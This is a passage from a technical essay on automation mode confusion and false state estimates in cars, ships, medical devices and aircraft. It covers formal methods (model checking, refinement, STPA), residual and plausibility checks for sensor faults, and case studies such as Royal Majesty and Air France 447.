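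In other crashes, software has failed to detect that its view of the road was poor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies only on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. It is meant to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

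According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the function might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026 the regulator moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. The regulator has not made a final finding, but if it is right about the suspected defect, drivers were relying on a warning that came too late to use.

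### Ships

#### Royal Majesty, 1995

Ships move slowly enough that a false estimate can last more than a day before it does harm. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver fell back to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. It beeped briefly, then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (solution) in small letters.

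Dead reckoning doesn't account for sideways drift from wind and current, so the error accumulates, as Schiaparelli's did. The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket the following night, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was, but nobody was hurt. The drift averaged only half a knot over about 33 hours.

The autopilot steered by the receiver's position without checking whether it came from satellites. As a safeguard, it compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if they differed too much. But with the antenna disconnected, the receiver had reverted to dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log that the autopilot used. This reversion created a common-cause failure in which the two positions agreed, so the alarm did not sound.

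The crew's checks had a similar flaw. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but took it from the same receiver. A second radio navigation system on the bridge would have shown the error, but they did not check against it. On the radar, one officer mistook a buoy for the one he expected at about that time and place. Another officer did not see the next buoy and reported passing it anyway. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, and also the shipping line's training and the design of the bridge system.

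#### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned in front of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's sensors and steering were working, but for about three minutes the crew did not know which control station was steering the ship.

1. The helmsman was having trouble handling both steering and engine speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the speed.
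2. In setting this up, the crew moved the steering to the second console as well, without realizing it. The steering system was in a backup mode in which one station could take control without the other's agreement.
3. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, and he reported a loss of steering. The rudder had been slightly to the right to hold the course. It moved to the centre with the transfer, and the ship began to turn left.
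4. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, so the sailor's command slowed only the left one, and the right one pushed the ship further into the turn.

The third step is mode confusion without a wrong action. The helmsman reported what he saw, and the crew began looking for a mechanical fault as a result. The fourth is a textbook mode error, because the same command would have slowed both propellers if the controls had been linked.

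The NTSB traced the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor. Some of the sailors on watch were temporarily assigned from a cruiser with different steering controls. In 2019 the Navy decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on this class of ship with physical ones, whose positions a sailor can see and feel.

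### Medical devices

The Strasbourg error was also easy to make with two syringe pumps once common in British hospitals and hospices. Both slowly emptied a syringe of medicine and looked nearly the same apart from their colour. One was set in millimetres of plunger travel per hour, and the other in millimetres per 24 hours. A nurse who entered the daily figure on the hourly pump would give the patient a day's medicine, often a strong painkiller, in one hour. This is the same mistake as entering "33" for an angle when the panel is set to rates, except that the pumps were two devices rather than two modes of one device. In 2010 the safety agency for England's health service told hospitals to replace these pumps with ones set in millilitres per hour.

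Anaesthetic machines can produce a mode error in the strict sense. During some heart operations, a heart-lung machine supplies the patient with oxygen, so the anaesthetist stops the ventilator and silences the alarm for missing breaths, on some machines by selecting a special mode. The team has to restart the ventilator when the heart takes over again. If they forget, the alarm that would normally warn them may still be off.

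#### Insulin and false glucose readings

Automated insulin delivery, used mainly by people with type 1 diabetes, is a control loop like an autothrottle. A sensor under the skin estimates blood glucose every few minutes from the fluid between cells, where glucose levels lag several minutes behind those in the blood. An algorithm then calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it.

The reading can be wrong in either direction. Sleeping on the sensor can produce a false low, and on some models paracetamol produces a false high. A simple correction rule shows why the false high is more dangerous in the short term. If $G$ is the measured glucose, $G_0$ the target and $S$ the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose, the dose is

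$$D = \frac{G - G_0}{S}.$$

Suppose the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre and $S$ is 50. If the true value is 120, the correct dose is 0.2 units, but a false reading of 250 would produce a dose of 2.8. The extra 2.6 units would lower glucose by 130, which is more than the true value. Real systems avoid giving such a dose at once by delivering insulin in small steps, limiting the rate and subtracting what is still active from earlier doses. These measures reduce the harm without detecting the error, like the limits on stabilizer movement in the revised MCAS.

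If the sensor reads falsely low, the system reduces or stops the insulin. This does little harm for an hour or so, but over many hours it can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. False lows can also mislead people who make the decisions themselves, and they may eat sugar or skip a dose when they need insulin. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could read too low for long periods, and reported seven deaths possibly connected with the fault.

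### Time, training and a safe stop

These cases differ from the aviation accidents mainly in how long people had to notice the problem, what they had learned about the system, and whether stopping would have helped:

| Case | Time available | What the operator had learned | Could it stop safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | About 100 seconds from idle thrust to impact | Trained on the 737, but not told which altimeter the autothrottle used | No |
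| San Antonio | Probably seconds | Manual did not mention the 65 mph rule | Only off the traffic lanes |
| Cruise | 0.05 seconds between stopping and moving again | Remote staff connected too late | Yes, and it had already stopped |
| Royal Majesty | About 33 hours | Inadequate training on the bridge system | Yes, in deep water |
| John S. McCain | About 3 minutes | Some sailors knew a different system | Not quickly, in heavy traffic |
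| Automated insulin | Minutes to hours | Usually some instruction from a clinic | For a few hours at most |

More time helps only if something prompts the operator to check. The officers of the Royal Majesty had over a thousand times as long as the Turkish Airlines crew and still did not find the error, because every routine check was consistent with it. Drivers have so little time that even a clear warning may be useless if they have stopped watching, which is why the rules for monitoring them are important.

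Training is also harder to require of car owners than of pilots or sailors. Five of the 16 Gothenburg drivers let go of the wheel in the wrong level, even though they had just heard how the two levels differed.

A car seems to have an advantage over an aircraft because it can stop. After a failure, an automated car aims for a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the standard behind the term requires only a stable stop, so the risk need not be minimal. The Cruise taxi did its worst damage while trying to reach that condition, because choosing a good place to stop depends on knowing what has just happened.

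Stopping in the wrong place can be deadly too, as it was for the Honda driver in San Antonio. BlueCruise can create the same danger. If the driver ignores every alert, it brakes the car in its lane, to about 6 mph if the lane markings are visible and to a complete stop if they are not. On a fast highway, the car is then stopped or crawling in front of other cars, some of which may have cruise control that ignores stationary vehicles.

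## Can analysis find these problems before a system is in use?

In most of these cases, investigators worked out how the design could mislead people or computers only after something had gone wrong. Much of that reasoning could have been done earlier. Engineers write down the rules for when an autopilot or cruise control changes mode, and an analyst can compare those rules with what an operator is likely to believe. Formal methods make this comparison mathematically, usually by having a computer search for any sequence of events after which the machine's state differs from what the operator believes it to be. Hazard analysis starts from dangerous commands and works back to what could make a controller give them.

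### Two state machines

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. An analyst can write one state machine for the equipment and another for the operator's mental model, feed both the same events, and look for a reachable combination of states in which the two differ on the current mode or the effect of an action.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident in which Degani was driving. He set the cruise control to 40 mph on a highway on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was engaged. He lifted his foot, planning to coast down the ramp and turn slowly into a busy intersection. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over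 again, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty at the time.

The car and driver can be in five combined states:

| Level | Cruise control | Who controls the speed | If the driver's foot is off the pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| 3 | On, speed stored, but the driver has braked | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
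| 4 | Engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the accelerator | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then enters level 5 |
| 5 | Engaged and active | Cruise control | The car holds the set speed |

On the ramp the car was in level 4, but Degani believed he was driving manually. The mismatch began at some point during the ten minutes at 60 mph. It stayed hidden until the speed fell to 40 mph, because above that speed the car responds to the accelerator the same way in levels 1 to 4.

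Forgetting was only part of the problem. Andre and Degani require that a driver be able to tell the state from the car itself, without remembering past actions. In this car the controls looked the same in levels 2 and 4, so even a driver who knew every rule could not tell what would happen after lifting off. If $d(s)$ is what the driver can see in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the car's response to an action $a$, their requirement amounts to

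$$d(s_1) = d(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a).$$

This is a strict standard, since people usually remember what they did a minute ago. But a light that came on when the cruise control was engaged would have been enough for the driver to tell these two levels apart.

### Searching for a missed altitude

A similar disagreement appeared in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had to climb to 5,000 feet and hold that altitude. The captain armed altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at a selected height. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to the mode that performs the level-off, and this indirect mode change also disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. That put the autopilot back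 into an ordinary climb, with no function armed to stop it at 5,000 feet. The captain noticed the problem at 5,000 feet, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

The only sign of the disarming was that "ALT" disappeared from the annunciator's window for armed modes. This happened a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel, so closer attention to the display could not have prevented the input, though it might have revealed the problem in the roughly 15 seconds that remained.

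Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, showed that a computer can find this sequence without a simulator or a crew. Model checking explores every state that a set of rules can reach. Rushby's model had three variables:

- the autopilot's vertical mode, $m$, which is vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold;
- $A$, which is true if the capture function is armed;
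- $B$, which is true if the pilot believes that a capture is in effect.

The imagined pilot has a simple mental model, in which a button switches the capture on or off and it otherwise stays on until the aircraft arrives. Pilot and autopilot agree if, in every reachable state,

$$B \iff (A \;\text{ or }\; m = \text{altitude capture}).$$

Six events can occur in any order: the pilot selects one of three modes or presses the capture button, or the aircraft nears the altitude or reaches it. Rushby ran a search program, Murφ, which found this path to a disagreement:

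| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed | Pilot believes capture is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The search took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz desktop computer.

#### Repairing the repair

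Leveson and the NASA researcher Everett Palmer had already found the same flaw by hand, using her list of confusing design features. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding the selected altitude. Rushby made that change in the model, and the next search found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed the altitude hold button during the climb, the autopilot now disarmed the capture, while the pilot still believed it was armed.

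Rushby then let altitude hold suspend the capture without disarming it. This exposed a third case, in which the pilot presses the capture button a second time to cancel, but the autopilot has already begun levelling off and continues. Rushby fixed this by making the button do nothing once levelling off has begun. The search then found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states. One is altitude capture, in which capture is always armed, and the other six are the remaining three modes, each with capture armed or not.

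The last repair is weaker than this result suggests, because it changed the imagined pilot as well as the autopilot. In the final model, neither responds to the button during altitude capture. A real pilot who didn't know this could still press the button and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, which produced many disagreements. When the model included a light showing whether capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, no disagreements remained after any of the pilot's actions. The simulator studies found that real pilots don't look that reliably, but the exercise shows that the light would carry enough information.

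The model leaves out speed, height and time, so it also allows some impossible sequences, such as reaching the altitude before getting near it. This can produce false alarms, but any disagreement of this kind in a fuller model would also appear in this one. Missing detail matters more when an analyst judges a repair. Leveson and Palmer warned that their change might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between modes, which can't be checked in a model without time. Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilots, and offered it as a demonstration of the method.

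### What makes an interface correct?

Rushby's rule covers one belief about one function. Degani and Michael Heymann developed more general conditions, which apply to any machine and user model. As Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe, they combine the two models and search for three kinds of state:

- in an error state, the user's model indicates one mode and the machine is in another;
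- in a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that the user's model leaves out;
- in an augmenting state, the user's model includes a mode change that the machine cannot make.

For a reachable pair, let $s$ be the machine's state, $u$ the mode in the user's model, and $c(s)$ the mode to which $s$ really belongs. Let $E_M(s)$ and $E_U(u)$ be the mode changes possible in the machine and in the user's model. The interface is correct if every reachable pair satisfies

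$$c(s) = u, \qquad E_M(s) \subseteq E_U(u), \qquad E_U(u) \subseteq E_M(s).$$

Degani's car on the exit ramp violated the first two conditions. The drivers in Gothenburg who tried to start Level 3 where it wasn't available encountered the third problem.

Bredereke and Lankenau consider full agreement stronger than necessary, because people are not surprised by what they know they cannot predict. For example, a caller who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone without knowing which, so neither is surprising. The caller would be surprised if the line stayed silent or their own phone began to ring.

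They express this with a relation from computer science called refinement. A trace is a sequence of events. A failure is a pair $(t, X)$, meaning that after the trace $t$ the system may refuse every event in the set $X$. A system $P$ refines a description $S$, written $S \sqsubseteq_F P$, if

$$\text{traces}(P) \subseteq \text{traces}(S) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{failures}(P) \subseteq \text{failures}(S).$$

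The first condition means $P$ never does anything $S$ rules out, such as ringing the caller's own phone. The second means $P$ never refuses something $S$ requires, as it would if the line were silent.

Now let $R$ be the machine's safety-relevant behavior and $M$ the user's mental model of it. People perceive the machine only through their senses, so let $\sigma(R)$ be the behavior as the user perceives it, and $\sigma_M(M)$ what the user expects to perceive. By Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, there is a mode confusion if and only if

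$$\sigma_M(M) \not\sqsubseteq_F \sigma(R).$$

This approach treats mode confusion as a mismatch between two written descriptions, which a program can check for. It covers surprises that could happen as well as those that already have.

#### A wheelchair and its designer

Bredereke and Lankenau applied the definition to Rolland, an electric wheelchair whose software steers around obstacles and then returns to the direction the user chose. They "interviewed" Lankenau for the mental model. He had used the wheelchair extensively and had seen its source code.

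Simply writing down what the user can perceive exposed one problem. In a tight turn, the back of the wheelchair swings outward, and the software may brake for an obstacle behind the user's head. The user sees a clear path and can't explain why the wheelchair has stopped. A light showing that obstacle avoidance is active would help.

The automated check then found two problems that were new to the researchers. One was that the user feels the joystick move before feeling the wheelchair respond, and so can give a second command in between. The researchers considered this harmless at 6 km/h. The other, more serious problem was that the user can turn the wheels while the wheelchair stands still, whereas Lankenau had believed that the steering always returned to straight ahead when it stopped. A user who doesn't know that the wheels can be turned at a standstill may be unable to turn tightly enough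 to get around a nearby obstacle.

The researchers resolved the second problem by correcting Lankenau's mental model and running the check again. The check then passed, but the correction would not help other users with the same belief. If an expert who had seen the code could make this mistake, novices probably could too. A note in the manual or a display of the steering angle would be a more useful fix.

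### Hazard analysis with STPA

State machines work best when an analyst already has a detailed design. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which can start from a rough diagram of who controls what. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply STPA to a chemical reactor. A computer opens one valve to let in a catalyst, which starts a heat-producing reaction, and another to let in cooling water.

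1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In a chemical plant, the loss might be deaths from toxic exposure, and the hazard a release of toxic chemicals.
2. The analyst draws the control structure. Here an operator starts and stops the process, the computer opens and closes the valves, and feedback returns to both.
3. For every command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. STPA uses the four categories in the table below.
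4. For every unsafe command, the analyst works out what could cause it.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open |
| The controller gives it | The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open |
| The timing or order is wrong | The computer closes the water valve before the catalyst valve closes |
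| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The computer stops closing the catalyst valve before it is fully closed |

Each entry gives a safety constraint. From the second, for example, it follows that the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open. A programmer could implement this as a check on a stored value, "water valve open", and the program would still be dangerous if that value were false. The last step therefore looks for ways the computer's process model could be wrong. The slides' general list of causes suggests several for this reactor:

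- the computer records the valve as open because it sent the command, but the valve has jammed and nothing measures its position;
- a position sensor is stuck at "open";
- the reading was correct, but the valve has closed since;
- the operator or another controller has closed the valve, and the computer received no message.

A flow meter in the water pipe would address all four causes if the computer required a recent reading before opening the catalyst valve. The first cause also occurred at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a control-room light went out when the system signalled a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

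STPA's main advantage is that it can identify hazards that arise without a component failing. An analyst who asked how Mars Polar Lander's computer could wrongly store "touchdown" would have had good reason to ask what besides landing could trip the leg sensors. But STPA only helps analysts find such questions, and engineers can still answer them badly. Boeing, for example, had considered an unwanted MCAS activation but underestimated the danger because of how it assumed pilots would respond.

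### When the model is right and the estimate is wrong

Giving the controller a process model with more states and fewer mistakes may not be enough to address these scenarios. Damodaran and Rowe show why in *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They study attacks on computer-controlled equipment, but a broken sensor can have the same effect as a sabotaged one.

They compare the controller's model with a hypothetical complete description of what the equipment can do. The controller's model is incomplete if it lacks a state or transition that can really occur, and incorrect if it contains one that can't. Inconsistency is a separate problem, in which the controller assigns the wrong state to the equipment, or none at all. Let $p$ be the true values of all the relevant variables, $\pi(p)$ the part available to the controller, and $F_r$ and $F_k$ the rules that turn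 these values into the real state and the controller's estimate. The two are inconsistent if

$$F_k(\pi(p)) \neq F_r(p) \quad\text{or}\quad F_k(\pi(p)) \text{ is undefined.}$$

Damodaran and Rowe prove that an incomplete model always allows at least one inconsistency, unless the controller correctly observes a transition that its model doesn't include, in which case it could at least raise an alarm. Their main example is a cash machine. A thief fits a device that catches the banknotes as they come out, waits for the customer to give up and leave, and then collects the notes. The machine's model has no state for trapped cash, so the machine registers the event as a customer taking the money. Damodaran and Rowe suggest a sensor and timer to detect cash left in the tray too long.

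This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because a controller can't correctly identify a state that isn't on its list. The more useful result is that the converse is false. A model can be complete and correct and still produce a false estimate. The paper's example is an elevator whose model correctly includes both possible moves, up a floor and down a floor, but a tampered sensor indicates "up" when the car has gone down. Adding states to the model would not help, because the fault is in the sensor signal.

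The Turkish Airlines 1951 accident was much like the elevator case. The landing flare is a real state that a 737 passes through on every normal landing. To avoid the accident, the autothrottle needed a correct height reading rather than another state. An analyst can allow for this in model checking by adding false readings as events, much as Rushby did with the forgetful pilot. Without such events, a successful check covers only flights on which the sensors are right.

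### How much can such analysis find?

#### Whose mental model?

Analysts can derive a user's mental model from training material, interviews or observation. Bredereke and Lankenau explain that this is difficult because users learn and forget, simplify what they know to suit the task, and may believe one thing in an interview and act on another. Two decades later, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, still found it challenging to extract an accurate mental model from an operator.

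This matters more for proving that a design has no faults than for finding them. Rushby asks only whether the design violates a plausible expectation, without trying to reproduce any particular pilot's thinking. If it does, the designers have something to fix, even if many pilots understand the system correctly. But if the check finds no violation, that result applies only to users who think as the model describes. Rushby also notes that the method doesn't cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty recalling the right mental model. The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong submode and did nothing may have had that difficulty.

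#### How large a system?

Every added variable multiplies the number of possible states. Thirty on-off variables allow $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. Rushby's altitude models had between 7 and 14 reachable states, while programs of this kind routinely handled tens of millions at the time. The detailed wheelchair model was far too large to check, so the researchers replaced its speed range of −42 to 84 centimetres per second with three values, "standstill", "slow" and "fast". Checking the simplified version involved about 100,000 states.

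Such simplification can leave out the details that cause a fault. On Qantas 72, for instance, the pitch-down depended on the exact timing of two data spikes. A model without a clock, like Rushby's, could not represent that timing.

Models that also describe the user's tasks reach the size limit sooner, according to Wang and Pinto, and models of human thought are even harder to check. Combining methods is one way around this. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines these two methods to look for automation surprises early in design. Wang and Pinto describe similar work on air traffic control, in which researchers simulate one scenario in detail, use a model checker to explore variations on it, and return any problem cases to the simulator.

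The work STPA requires also grows quickly with the number of variables in the process model. In the more rigorous form of STPA, the analyst lists every combination of the variables' values for each command. Ten variables with three values each give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations per command. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that this makes exhaustive analysis infeasible for complex systems, and that, in any case, designers can't foresee every hazardous situation, especially when components change their behavior in use.

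#### Did it find anything that testing had missed?

Formal analysis has found some faults that careful people had overlooked:

| System | What the analysis found | What people already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude capture, original design | The path to a missed altitude | A crew had already met it in a simulator |
| Altitude capture, first repair | The hold button disarms the capture | The manual analysis had not reported it |
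| Wheelchair | A false belief about steering at a standstill | It was new to the researchers |
| Flight guidance software studied by Joshi and colleagues | Further ways to enter one mode | The researchers' own list had left them out |

These results show that a computer can find problems that experts miss when reading a specification. They are weaker evidence on how analysis compares with testing, because none comes from a trial in which one team tested a design while another analyzed it. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that exploring a simplified model completely usually finds more problems than testing part of the real system. That may well be true of cockpits too, but a test pilot can reveal attention problems that the model leaves out, so Rushby recommends using both.

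Leveson's preface also gives only limited evidence for STPA. She writes that her group has found STPA more effective, cheaper and easier to use than existing techniques. The group's experience includes work on real systems, but Leveson is assessing a method she developed herself.

An exhaustive search also covers only the events that somebody has listed. Harel gives the example of a 2001 incident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in which someone changed the battery in a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit reset to its navigation mode and replaced the target's coordinates with its own position. A model checker could have found this sequence of a few steps almost instantly, but only if the analyst had thought to include a battery change.

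Harel proposes continuing the analysis while the system is running. Designers would define a limited set of operating scenarios, and the system would keep checking that all its components were following the same one. If they were not, it would suspend normal operation until they were, and if it could not identify the scenario, it would switch to a safe mode. This check could have caught the GPS unit's reset, because the unit's mode no longer matched its task. It would be less useful when components are consistent with each other but wrong, as the autopilot and GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty were for more than a day.

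## How can a controller detect a wrong estimate, and what should it do then?

Design analysis can miss faults, so a controller also has to check its state estimate while running. It can compare a reading with a prediction, with what is physically possible, or with evidence from a different kind of sensor. But detecting a wrong estimate doesn't give the controller the right one, and it still has to control the engines, brakes or control surfaces in the meantime.

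### Comparing a reading with a prediction

In a residual test, a model predicts what a sensor should read, using the machine's recent behavior and its other sensors. If $y$ is the reading and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, the residual is

$$r = y - \hat{y},$$

and the controller declares a fault if the size of $r$ exceeds a threshold $T$.

Airspeed is a good example. Airliners measure it with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals can block the tubes, and the computed speed then drops although the aircraft has not slowed down. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation of the loss of Air France flight 447, gives figures for an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind. The aircraft moves through the air at 461 knots and over the ground at 431. If ice cuts the measured Mach number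 from 0.8 to 0.3, the computed airspeed falls to 182 knots, while the ground speed stays the same. A model that assumes the wind is what it was a moment ago still predicts 431 + 30 = 461 knots, so

$$r = 182 - 461 = -279 \text{ knots}.$$

For the reading to be right, the headwind would have to have become a 249-knot tailwind within seconds.

Any sensible threshold would catch an error this large. Smaller ones are harder, because the residual is never exactly zero even when everything works. Winds shift, sensors are noisy and models simplify. Suppose, as an invented example, that a healthy sensor's residual follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 knots, that the computer tests it once a second, and that a fault makes the reading 20 knots too low:

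| Threshold (knots) | False alarms per hour | Chance that one test misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164 | 2% |
| 15 | 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.002 | 84% |

No threshold in the table gives both few false alarms and few misses. A more accurate prediction would make both possible by narrowing the spread. With a standard deviation of 2.5 knots, a threshold of 12.5 knots would produce about one false alarm every 500 hours and miss the fault in 0.1% of tests.

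The prediction must not depend on the faulty sensor. If the model starts from the sensor's earlier readings, a slow drift shifts $y$ and $\hat{y}$ together and the residual stays small. The Royal Majesty's position alarm was also a residual test, and a similar dependence kept it silent.

### Plausibility and persistence

Plausibility limits need a much simpler model. A range limit rejects values that can't occur, such as Schiaparelli's estimate that it was below ground, and a rate limit rejects changes that can't occur. The A330's flight-control computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. According to BEA, they also revert to a simpler mode if that value falls by more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner in cruise could hardly slow down that fast, as it would mean decelerating at about 1.6 g. The check is valuable because voting may not detect ice that blocks several probes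 at once.

Rate limits miss slow errors and readings that have stopped changing, like those from the frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829. To catch stuck readings, a controller could look for too little movement, since a working angle-of-attack vane moves slightly all the time in flight. Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system similarly uses knowledge of how a vane should behave during take-off.

A persistence check makes the controller wait until a condition has lasted for a set time before acting on it. In the invented airspeed example, requiring three readings in a row beyond 15 knots would cut false alarms from ten an hour to one in about 14,000 hours, and detecting the fault would take about four seconds on average. These figures hold only if the errors in successive readings are independent. A gust that lasts five seconds affects five readings, so the real improvement would be much smaller.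 The wait has to be longer than the disturbances it is meant to filter out. Mars Polar Lander's two-reading check was too short to exclude the jolt from its legs.

The controller also needs a rule for when to trust a sensor again. The A330's guidance computers accept airspeed data once at least two of the three sources have agreed for about a second. BEA examined 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed in cruise. On two of them, the autopilot was back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. Icing can affect two probes in similar ways, so a second of agreement is weak evidence that they have recovered.

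### What a dissimilar source changes

A sensor that is rarely wrong can still be wrong in half the cases that matter. Suppose, as another invented example, that an aircraft truly comes close to a stall once in 100,000 flight hours, and that its angle-of-attack sensor falsely reads high equally often. If a protection function lowers the nose whenever the reading is high, the probability that an activation is mistaken is

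$$\frac{1/100{,}000}{1/100{,}000 + 1/100{,}000} = 50\%.$$

A high reading from this sensor is as likely to be false as to indicate a real near-stall, because the two are equally rare. An aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year would get a false high reading once in 25 years, which is excellent by most standards.

Now add a second source that works on a different principle and gives the right answer 99% of the time in either situation. The function acts only if both sources indicate a near-stall. In 10 million flight hours, the results would be roughly:

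| Evidence required | Correct activations | Mistaken activations | Near-stalls missed | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Both sources, with independent errors | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Both sources, if 10% of false readings have a cause that corrupts both | 99 | 11 | 1 | 10% |

The second source removes almost all the mistaken activations but causes the system to miss one near-stall. Most of the reduction depends on using a different kind of source, because a second vane of the same type, in the same rain, would share many more causes of error with the first.

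Most airliners already carry the instruments for a dissimilar estimate of angle of attack. With the wings level and little wind, it is about

$$\alpha \approx \theta - \gamma,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and $\gamma$ the angle of the flight path. The last values recorded on Air France 447 were a nose angle of 16.2 degrees up, a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent of 10,912 feet per minute. These put the flight path about 45 degrees below the horizon and the angle of attack at about 61 degrees. A 30-knot wind would change the result by less than 10 degrees, so the aircraft was plainly stalled whatever its vanes or pitot probes indicated.

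The same estimate is much less useful for detecting the approach to a stall. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the A330's normal angle of attack is about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning. At that speed, an updraught of 6 metres per second raises the true angle by 1.5 degrees without immediately changing $\theta$ or $\gamma$. An inertial estimate can therefore confirm or rule out a deep stall, but it can't replace a working vane.

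### Choosing a response

Once a check has failed, the controller has five main options:

| Response | When it is reasonably safe |
|---|---|
| Hold the last good value | The interruption is short compared with the time in which the true value can change much |
| Ask the operator to take over | The operator has time, reliable information and recent practice |
| Reduce the function's authority | The machine can do without the full action, and the operator can overcome what remains |
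| Revert to a simpler mode | That mode doesn't need the doubtful data, and the operator knows what has changed |
| Stop | A safe stopped state exists, and the controller can tell how to reach it |

Holding a value is the least disruptive option, but the value may have been unusual when the fault occurred. If an A330's autothrust disconnects because of a fault, a function called thrust lock keeps the engines at their current setting until a pilot moves the levers or presses a button. On Air France 447, the autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly. Thrust lock therefore held the engines at 84% of their rated fan speed, when level flight needed 95%, according to BEA. A setting known to be safe for the flight phase would have been better. The pilots' procedure for unreliable airspeed uses this principle, giving them a nose angle and a thrust setting that keep the aircraft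 flying safely without a speed reading.

Reducing authority can work without any detection, as the limits on the revised MCAS do. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and even a car can do harm on the way to a safe stop, as the Cruise taxi did.

Asking the operator to take over often works. In August 2021, the autopilot and autothrust of an Airbus A319 flying from Edinburgh to London disconnected because its inertial reference system was drifting. Vertical shocks from an uneven runway repair had disturbed the system during take-off. The crew re-engaged both after several minutes, lost them again on the approach and landed safely, according to the AAIB, Britain's accident investigators.

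In June 2019, an airspeed fault on a Boeing 747 leaving London set off conflicting overspeed and stall warnings at the top of the climb. According to the AAIB, the crew correctly followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but also followed the stall procedure, which they did not need. When a controller hands over control because its data are bad, other systems may still issue warnings based on the same data.

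### Air France 447: a correct detection and an abrupt handover

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes for about a minute. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the first false readings, killing all 228 people on board.

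| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the flight controls revert; the aircraft rolls right, and the pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| about 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed becomes valid again, at 223 knots, about 50 below the cruise value |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps making nose-up inputs |
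| about 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots |
| about 02:11:42 | The captain returns; the stall warning stops, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end |

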